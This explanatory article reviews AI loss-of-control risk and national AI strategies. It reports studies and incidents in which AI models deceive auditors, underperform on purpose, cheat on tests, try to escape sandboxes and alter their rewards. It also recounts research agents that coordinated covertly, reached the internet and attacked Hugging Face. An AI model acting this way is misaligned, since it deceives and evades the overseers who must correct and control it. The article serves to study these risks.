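# Loss of control over AI that surpasses human intelligence, and its absence from national AI strategies

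## What do "superintelligence", "loss of control" and "national AI strategy" mean?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence means that people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system. Some researchers think this could happen if companies build AI that is more capable than the people who supervise it, and some of them consider human extinction a possible outcome. Other researchers find this implausible. Governments have published dozens of national AI strategies, which set out a country's aims for AI and the measures to reach them, but these often contain little or nothing about loss of control.

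Several of the key terms have competing definitions. The choice between them matters because loss of control has already happened under its loosest definition.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning new things. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Writers mostly agree on the wording. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 public call for a ban on building it, uses almost the same words.

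AGI is the more troublesome term. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test. That same month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called such declarations premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

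OpenAI and Google DeepMind define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind means a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. A model could do most office work better than people do and still fall short of the second definition, for instance because it cannot keep learning from experience. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) recounts a much harder test proposed by Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity.

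In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure AGI against the abilities of a well-educated adult. Following a leading psychological theory of human cognition, they divided these into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The method is good for locating weaknesses but less good for deciding whether a system has reached AGI. The equal weights are a choice, so a system could score 90% and still lack an ability that almost every job requires.

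*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differing definitions of AGI. Readers therefore learn little from a predicted date unless the forecaster also defines the term.

The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is blurred too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places a system that matches human experts across a broad set of tasks somewhere between the two. Such a system would already exceed any individual, since no one is an expert in everything. The paper also notes that people allowed to use any tool could in principle match a superintelligence at every task by first building one. A comparison with humans therefore has to specify which tools they can use.

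### Loss of control and its degrees

Researchers do not agree on how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it. Some reserve the term "loss of control" for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". They also disagree about what counts as losing control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compares the existing definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large panel of experts, applies the term only when AI systems are outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

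In one incident, a coding agent wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the European wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the panel's wording, because people regained control easily.

To find out what researchers have in mind when they use the term, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and 12 of these contained enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They then scored each of the 12 from 0 to 100 for severity (how many people the event harms, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Damage served as the stand-in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

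score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Human extinction is at the top of the scale, at $550 trillion in damage. A score of about 62 corresponds to $1.4 billion in damage, the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The researchers derived three degrees from these two reference points.

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. A shopper told OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and the agent went ahead and bought it without asking.
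- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, staff pull the systems offline, and recovery takes a long time.
- **Strict loss of control** is total and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. Everyday life offers no real example. The nearest is the disappearance of an animal species, which no later effort reverses.

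Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation, and Stix and colleagues conclude that Deviation is not properly loss of control. Their evidence for this is weaker than it appears. They chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write such works have little reason to describe a botched purchase. They also used one damage figure to score both severity and persistence, so the study does not measure the two separately. The practical argument for their conclusion is stronger, because if every disobedient shopping agent counted, officials would receive warnings every week and start to ignore them. Small deviations may still be early warnings of larger ones, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge.

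The definition in the newer *International AI Safety Report 2026* fits this view. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This covers the Bounded and Strict degrees but not Deviation. The report also distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems themselves undermine control, from a passive one, in which people hand over so many decisions that their control fades through over-reliance, with no obvious moment to raise an alarm.

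### Misuse, malfunction and the scale of harm

Misuse differs from loss of control because the AI does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user, as when a model helps a terrorist make a weapon. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accordingly treat rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI as three threats to national security, each with its own remedies. Loss of control also differs from an ordinary malfunction because people can no longer correct what the AI does. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a lawyer who notices can strike it out.

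According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control could happen only if an AI system had the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. The usual worry about propensity is misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

These categories can overlap. A person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape oversight, which starts as misuse and ends as loss of control. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction, with no misaligned goal behind it, could set off the same chain of events in a system with enough access and power. An event therefore counts as loss of control if people can no longer stop the system, whatever the cause.

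A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the collapse of vital systems. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Humanity can recover from a catastrophe but not from an existential loss. Much of the Bounded range would be catastrophic, and Strict loss of control would be existential. The match is imperfect because Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study, and it would also be an existential loss if humanity survived with no say over its future.

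### A short history of the idea

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, who developed much of the theory behind computing, said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people who cannot interrupt a machine had better be sure of the purpose they give it.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI that does the research behind more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. Good thought the first machine to surpass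 humans in this way would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these remarks into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures show that the concern had reached the people building the technology. They are weaker evidence of concern about loss of control in particular, because the statement gives no mechanism and a signatory might have had engineered pandemics in mind. The signatories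 of the 2025 call for a ban went much further. According to the center's AI Safety Newsletter, they want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The leading public models now include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026, which can work for long periods towards a goal that a user sets. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described AI agents as reliably failing on longer tasks. By November an Anthropic engineer had given Fable 5.2 an empty folder, and the model had coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce an operating system that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. A proof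 of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was announced the same month, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was produced using Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Performance remains uneven. On a test about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts, by OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, taking AGI to mean an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. The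 model wrote him a research paper with a clever design, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. AI has thus passed the best humans at some tasks but is not yet superintelligent.

### National AI strategies

A ministry for the economy, science or digital affairs usually drafts a national AI strategy, often after consulting companies and universities. Canada launched the first in 2017, a research programme worth 125 million Canadian dollars, most of it for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Its purpose was to keep scientific talent in the country, and many later strategies had similar economic aims.

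An early survey, Brookings' *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, covered 34 plans totalling more than 1,700 pages. Governments most often saw opportunities in health care, technology, agriculture and manufacturing. The risks they discussed were mainly social inequality, opaque algorithms and how to regulate systems that fail. The researchers called the plans "far more aspirational than practical". Most gave little or no detail on who would carry them out and by when, and they tended to ignore funding realities.

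A country can leave loss of control out of its AI strategy and still deal with it in another government document, such as a law, a national risk assessment or a security plan. A law creates duties that courts can enforce, whereas a strategy usually binds nobody outside government. A national risk assessment ranks possible emergencies by likelihood and impact, and governments often publish a version of it as a risk register. A security plan assigns agencies to particular threats, and governments may keep parts of it secret.

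Four questions help in reading any of these documents:

1. Does the government name loss of control, in those words or in others that plainly mean the same?
2. Does it assess the risk, with some judgement of how likely and how severe it is?
3. Does it make a particular body responsible?
4. Does it fund or require any action?

A "no" to the first question is the weakest evidence of neglect. The vocabulary is new, and most of the works that Stix and colleagues reviewed never used the phrase "loss of control", including works with scenarios that fitted the definitions. An official may write "human oversight" or "safety of advanced models" and mean the same danger. The presence of the phrase proves equally little, because a ministry can express concern without acting on it. Action is easier to verify, because an office has staff, a programme has a budget line and a legal duty has a text. A reader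 who searches a country's strategy, laws and budgets and finds none of these has good reason to think that nobody has been assigned to work on the danger. The main exception is secret work, which the public cannot check.

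## Why might an AI more capable than its developers be hard to control?

No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test directly whether people could control one. The case for concern is an argument, which in its usual form has six premises:

1. Companies can build AI systems that are more capable than the people who supervise them.
2. They have strong incentives to build these systems as agents, which make plans and carry them out.
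3. Training rewards measured success. This can differ from what the developers intended, so a system may end up pursuing the wrong goal.
4. An agent with the wrong goal has reasons to resist correction, almost whatever the goal is.
5. People cannot reliably check work that they do not understand, so they may not notice that the goal is wrong.
6. Competition rewards those who deploy a system early, before they have solved these problems.

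Recent progress has made it much easier to believe that companies will build such agents. Philosophers still dispute whether the agents would resist correction.

### Capable systems that plan

The human brain is unlikely to be the upper limit of intelligence. Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that the brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run through about two billion cycles a second. Speed alone does not make a system intelligent, but these figures give no reason to think progress must stop at the human level. Stronger evidence is that machines have already overtaken people at particular tasks, such as calculation and game-playing.

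Carlsmith's argument requires only that an AI system outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military planning. The system could still be weak in other areas, as AI is now at learning from experience.

Some writers argue that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about creating something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers shape the systems they build.

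Developers have an incentive to build agents because customers want work done without a person having to act on each answer. They do not need a new kind of AI for this, as Tarsney explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). They can put a language model inside a program that gives it an objective, carries out its plan and feeds back the results. Companies now sell agents that work for days at a time. This has largely removed the suspicion, still reasonable in 2021, that collections of specialised tools would do most tasks instead.

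### How training can produce the wrong goal

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. During training, the model predicts the next word over and over in a huge collection of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's accuracy, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it.

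Later the developers use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. The algorithm again adjusts every weight:

change in weight = step size × (gain in expected reward per unit increase in that weight)

Over many repetitions, training makes behaviour that earns high rewards more likely. Developers can convey their intentions only through the examples and scores they choose, and nobody writes a goal into the finished system. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that such systems are "grown—not built".

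Training of this kind can go wrong through what researchers call reward gaming, which happens when the reward measures something slightly different from what the developers want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recounts an experiment in which an agent was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for seeing as few dry ones as possible. It could do this by watering every plant repeatedly or by putting a bucket over its head. The bucket was less work and scored just as well, so the agent learned to use it and the tomatoes went dry. In another case, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the red brick's height, but it learned to stand the red brick on end instead.

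A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, the learned goal fits the training situations but leads to bad behaviour in new ones. In an experiment that shows how this happens, an agent moved through a virtual world, picking up keys and using them to open chests, and the researchers rewarded it for opened chests.

Suppose a training level has two keys and six chests, each key opens one chest, and each opened chest earns one point. An agent whose only goal is to open chests collects both keys, opens two chests and scores 2. An agent that also has collecting keys as a goal in itself gets the same score. The training algorithm adjusts weights according to the score, so it does not favour one agent over the other. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the first agent takes three keys, opens all the chests and stops. The second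 keeps gathering keys while the chests stay shut. The agent in the experiment did much the same when keys were plentiful. It was still as good at finding things, but it used that skill for the wrong purpose.

Thorstad accepts that such errors occur but doubts that they would grow into catastrophes. The examples come from very simple systems. A model that covers nearly all areas of human knowledge has been trained on far more situations and can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. In a well-known example by Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to find a quick cure for cancer gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

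The refusal shows that a language model can understand an instruction better than the tomato agent could. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a model trained to produce answers that people approve of would give the same one whatever it later did. Broad training makes strange generalisations less likely, but developers cannot include every situation in it, and a real opportunity to take power from them is one of the hardest to include. The experiments establish that training can produce unintended goals, but not that it will give a highly capable model a goal so bad, and so strong, that the model would sacrifice human interests to reach it.

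### Why a misaligned agent might resist correction

Suppose the key-collecting agent is far more capable and knows it has developers, who notice the closed chests and decide to retrain it. Successful retraining would make it collect fewer keys, so preventing the retraining serves its goal, as does staying switched on. An agent that can plan ahead would have reason to do both, even if it had no fear of death or hostility to people.

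Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), wrote that even agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would often "care instrumentally to some degree" about it. Carlsmith explains why this matters by comparing it with nuclear accidents. A capable agent with a conflicting goal might work against the people trying to control it, whereas radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

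In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis with a theorem about how many goals favour keeping options open. In a much simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two other states. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three states in six orders, and shutdown has the highest value in only two of them. With nine alternatives to shutdown instead of two, it has the highest value in only a tenth of the orders, so most goals, counted this way, favour staying on.

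Thorstad objects that a count of possible goals is weak evidence of the goals an actual agent will have. Most ways of rearranging a decent person's values would produce a criminal, but that does not mean the person narrowly escaped becoming one. Neither upbringing nor training produces values at random. Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one describes the choice. If one replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever, the theorem implies that most goals favour counting sheep. A sensible agent would presumably treat all those states as much the same, but then the number of states should not have mattered for shutdown either.

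Tarsney offers a defence that partly avoids this problem. If one position gives an agent every option that another does, plus some extra ones, the agent can expect to do at least as well there whatever it values, and to this extent power is useful for any goal. Real choices are often less clear, though. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25%. An agent for which nine outcomes are good and one is terrible should rule out the terrible one. If only one outcome is good, the agent should raise its probability, since ruling out another would leave it with a chance of only 11%. Neither option gives more power in general, so nobody can predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goal.

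Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many strong competitors, where a bid for power is risky. Superintelligence matters to the argument because a system far more capable than everyone else might have a better chance of gaining such power.

Thorstad's other main objection is that agents do not pursue everything useful to them. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Anyone arguing that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe has to show that AI agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful.

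The usual reply is that people have scruples because of their upbringing and the kind of creature they are, and that developers cannot yet be sure of giving AI anything equivalent. This is a fair reply, but it means that instrumental convergence is not enough by itself to make AI dangerous. It explains why a badly misaligned agent would be hard to correct, but not how likely training is to produce one. Tarsney accepts this too, and does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that even random goals would only bias an agent towards certain choices, not guarantee them. For a risk of this size, a bias may be enough to worry about. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough.

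### Checking work that people do not understand

If developers could see what goal a model had learned, they could retrain it before it became dangerous. At present they mostly have to infer the goal from the model's behaviour. Krueger told the parliamentarians that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A test covers a limited number of situations, so a model that passes may still behave dangerously in a situation that was not tested. Engineers cannot test a bridge in every situation either, but they understand why it stands and can calculate what load it will bear. Nobody understands a large neural network well enough to make a similar calculation.

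A capable model could also recognise when it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists "situational awareness" among the preconditions for catastrophe, meaning that a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A misaligned system with this awareness would have a reason to behave well until its developers released it. Carlsmith compares the problem to catching lies, which adults find easy when the liar is a small child but much harder when the liar is an adult cleverer than they are.

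People can sometimes check the work of a system more capable than they are. A short program can check every step of a computer-readable proof, even one that no human could have found, because proofs have an exact standard of correctness. No such standard exists for judging whether a long business plan serves the company, or whether a new model has the goals its developers wanted. Other AI systems can help examine such work and may find faults that people miss, but developers then need some reason to trust those systems.

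### Competition and early deployment

Companies have little reason to release a system that plainly disobeys them, because nobody would buy it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the danger lies in systems that are very useful and seem to behave well. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than humans and can design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes for whoever employs them. The chimpanzees cooperate for food and entertainment, and would take power if that got them more of either. Some people would use them anyway, for example during a pandemic, and would gain an advantage over those who refused.

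A company that releases a risky model keeps the profit, while everyone shares the danger, much as with carbon emissions. Risks that each company can truthfully call small add up when many companies take them. If twenty developers each have an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is 33%.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state hurrying to get ahead of its rivals could accidentally lose control of its AI and endanger all the others. They also think this danger could slow the race, because rivals who feel threatened might sabotage the leading project.

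Competition does not always make companies neglect safety. Carlsmith notes that drug companies gain a great deal from being first to market, yet regulators and courts have kept them from skipping trials. Whether AI developers cut corners depends on the rules they work under, so governments have more control over whether this premise holds than over the other premises.

### How fast could AI improve itself?

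None of the six premises requires a sudden jump in ability. Speed matters because it determines how long people have to notice a problem and fix it. The main reason to expect great speed is the recursive self-improvement that Good imagined in 1965. Bostrom summed up the pace in a simple ratio:

speed of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of the next improvement

Research effort and the work needed for each improvement can both grow, and whether progress speeds up depends on which grows faster. Suppose AI does all the research, each doubling of its capability doubles the research effort, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next takes 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2) and the one after that just under 7, so progress speeds up even though improvements get harder to find. If each new doubling needs three times as much work,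 the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that AI progress is more likely to slow down than to keep accelerating, because good ideas tend to become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies spent vastly more on research. Fast growth can also stop without much warning. In 1960, after decades of accelerating population growth, researchers published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth later slowed.

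Bottlenecks could slow AI research too. If AI makes nine-tenths of the research process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Experiments might well be the slow part, because new training methods have to be tested on scarce chips, and even clever researchers cannot build a chip factory quickly. Extra computing power also brings smaller gains than one might expect. Thorstad reports that in chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

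*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, separates strong versions of the hypothesis from weak ones and argues that the weak version is far easier to defend and nearly as worrying. Thorstad's own bottleneck example supports this argument. A tenfold speed-up would not be an explosion, but it would compress a decade of AI progress into a year, and few governments could write and pass a law in that time.

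The two sides also disagree about the value of adding copies of an AI researcher. A critic of the paper pointed out that a thousand copies of one brilliant engineer would share the same blind spots. The reply was that a company hiring a thousand more people also has to accept progressively less talented ones, and that copies can retrain in different fields.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070, ending with existential catastrophe, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six claims are true. The last column shows the result if the first claim is certain.

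| Claim | Probability | Running product | Running product if the first claim is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable systems that plan and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% | 100% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 32% |
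| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

The original estimate was about 5%. It rises to about 8% if such systems are certain to be feasible, which is a reasonable assumption in late 2026, and to about 10% if the incentives are also certain.

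This arithmetic doesn't change the other numbers, which is probably a mistake. Carlsmith gave only 40% to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build, partly because 50 years is a long time to work on the problem. If the systems arrive decades early, researchers will have had less time to prepare, and there will be more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. Both are reasons to raise the later numbers.

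Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had never treated the original figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

Critics argue that this method can underestimate the risk. People hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to produce a lower answer. They may also judge the later claims without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. If AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, for example, people are coping badly, which makes the next failure more likely. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the six claims is false.

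Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes forecasts that show how large the effect can be. They came from a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Multiplying the group's typical answers for the six claims gives about 0.2%, but the group said 1%, five times as much, when asked directly for the chance that all six would come true.

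Carlsmith replies that using fewer steps is also flawed, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is a weak check, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. The calculation is most useful for locating disagreements. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that companies would build such systems and that safe ones would be much harder to build. But they were far more confident that people would contain the damage. They put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster leading to the disempowerment of humanity at only 5%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

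Carlsmith's estimate counts only catastrophes in which misaligned systems seek power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted for discussion, warned that a narrow definition of the risk lowers the estimate and may give readers a false sense of security.

### Losing control by handing it over

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Krueger expects society to hand political power to AI systems that make decisions too quickly for people to participate meaningfully, even if companies keep control of superintelligent AI at first.

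A retailer might begin by letting an AI system reorder stock, with a manager approving each order. The system makes fewer mistakes than the manager, so the company drops the approvals and later lets the system set prices and choose suppliers. Competitors that keep human approval are slower and more expensive, so they have to drop it too. The people who knew how to do the work retire, and nobody replaces them. After some years, the managers can still switch the system off, but if they did, the shelves would be empty within days. If hospitals, banks and ministries have come to depend on AI in the same way, people can no longer stop their AI systems without causing more disruption than they would accept.

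Delegation is often harmless. Passengers cannot fly the plane and few citizens could run a power station, but society keeps control of both because some people understand the technology and others can replace those people. Delegation becomes dangerous when nobody is left who could judge the system's decisions or do the work without it. A government might also become less responsive to its citizens if it no longer needed their labour or the taxes on their wages.

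Nobody has shown at what point delegation becomes irreversible. The retailer could keep it reversible by training staff and practising without the system, but it would have to pay for this every year while its competitors did not. Chin draws on a theory of industrial accidents in which small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. Safety tests of individual models could similarly miss a gradual loss of control, because every model involved might be doing exactly what its users asked.

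## What have tests and incidents shown so far?

The tomato-watering agent and the key collector were simple systems in artificial worlds. Since 2025 researchers have found similar behaviour in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In the summer of 2026 some of these models broke into the computers of real organisations. Controlled tests can measure how often a model misbehaves, but only in situations that researchers choose. Unplanned incidents prove that misbehaviour can happen in the real world, but they can't reliably show how often, because companies find only what they look for. Outside reviewers can check a company's safety claims only to the extent that the company lets them.

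### Controlled tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Apollo Research tested whether the model would deceive people to reach a goal. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, and that it used tools after promising never to use them. It also did badly on purpose in some tests so that nobody would remove an ability it needed for a long-term goal. It deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

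Underperforming to keep an ability is the kind of resistance to correction that instrumental convergence predicts. But the goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced how much it deceived. The test therefore shows what a model may do to pursue a goal that someone gives it, but is much weaker evidence that training produces such goals.

*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions signs that models sometimes act with later versions of themselves in mind. A model that did this during training could in principle keep a goal that the training should have removed. Occasional behaviour of this kind is far from a consistent strategy.

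Cheating is much more common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for it in its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find hidden data, the "flag", in a simulated network while following rules about what it may attack. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. A second AI system read the full record of each attempt and marked any action that broke the rules. Researchers checked this system against examples of cheating that people had identified.

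UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* shows that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems that were not the target. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

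When researchers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. The models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The institute treats its counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own search of old test records.

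More capable models did not cheat more often in the British tests, and the institute concludes that training methods matter a great deal. Cheating is therefore probably not an inevitable result of making AI more capable. But the institute warns that the same rate of cheating could do more harm as models improve, because they may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

Even a low rate of cheating would matter with many agents at work. If agents cheated on 1% of a million tasks, they would cheat on 10,000. Ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat than cybersecurity tests do, so nobody can apply the institute's results directly to everyday use.

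ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, a Japanese news report, describes how Anthropic looked for a cause by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model had gamed the reward or could do so. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attack outside systems and change its own reward. The same model had not behaved that badly before this training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

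This is better evidence than a count of bad behaviour because it compares the same model before and after training. It supports the view that small shortcuts in training can grow into more dangerous habits. The training was far more concentrated than normal, but the problem was real. Anthropic found faults such as reward gaming and configuration errors in more than 10% of the reinforcement learning environments it was using.

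### How OpenAI's agents left their test environment

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what an agent can affect. Many of the agents were not allowed to use the internet or contact one another, but they could fetch software from a shared internal store.

On May 12 an agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. Others later used the store as a message board, and some found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In early July heavy use by the agents crashed the store. The people leading the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board, and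 testing resumed.

On July 8 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks set up a new board and looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed there.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what happened next. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own commands on its servers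 and obtained some private data.

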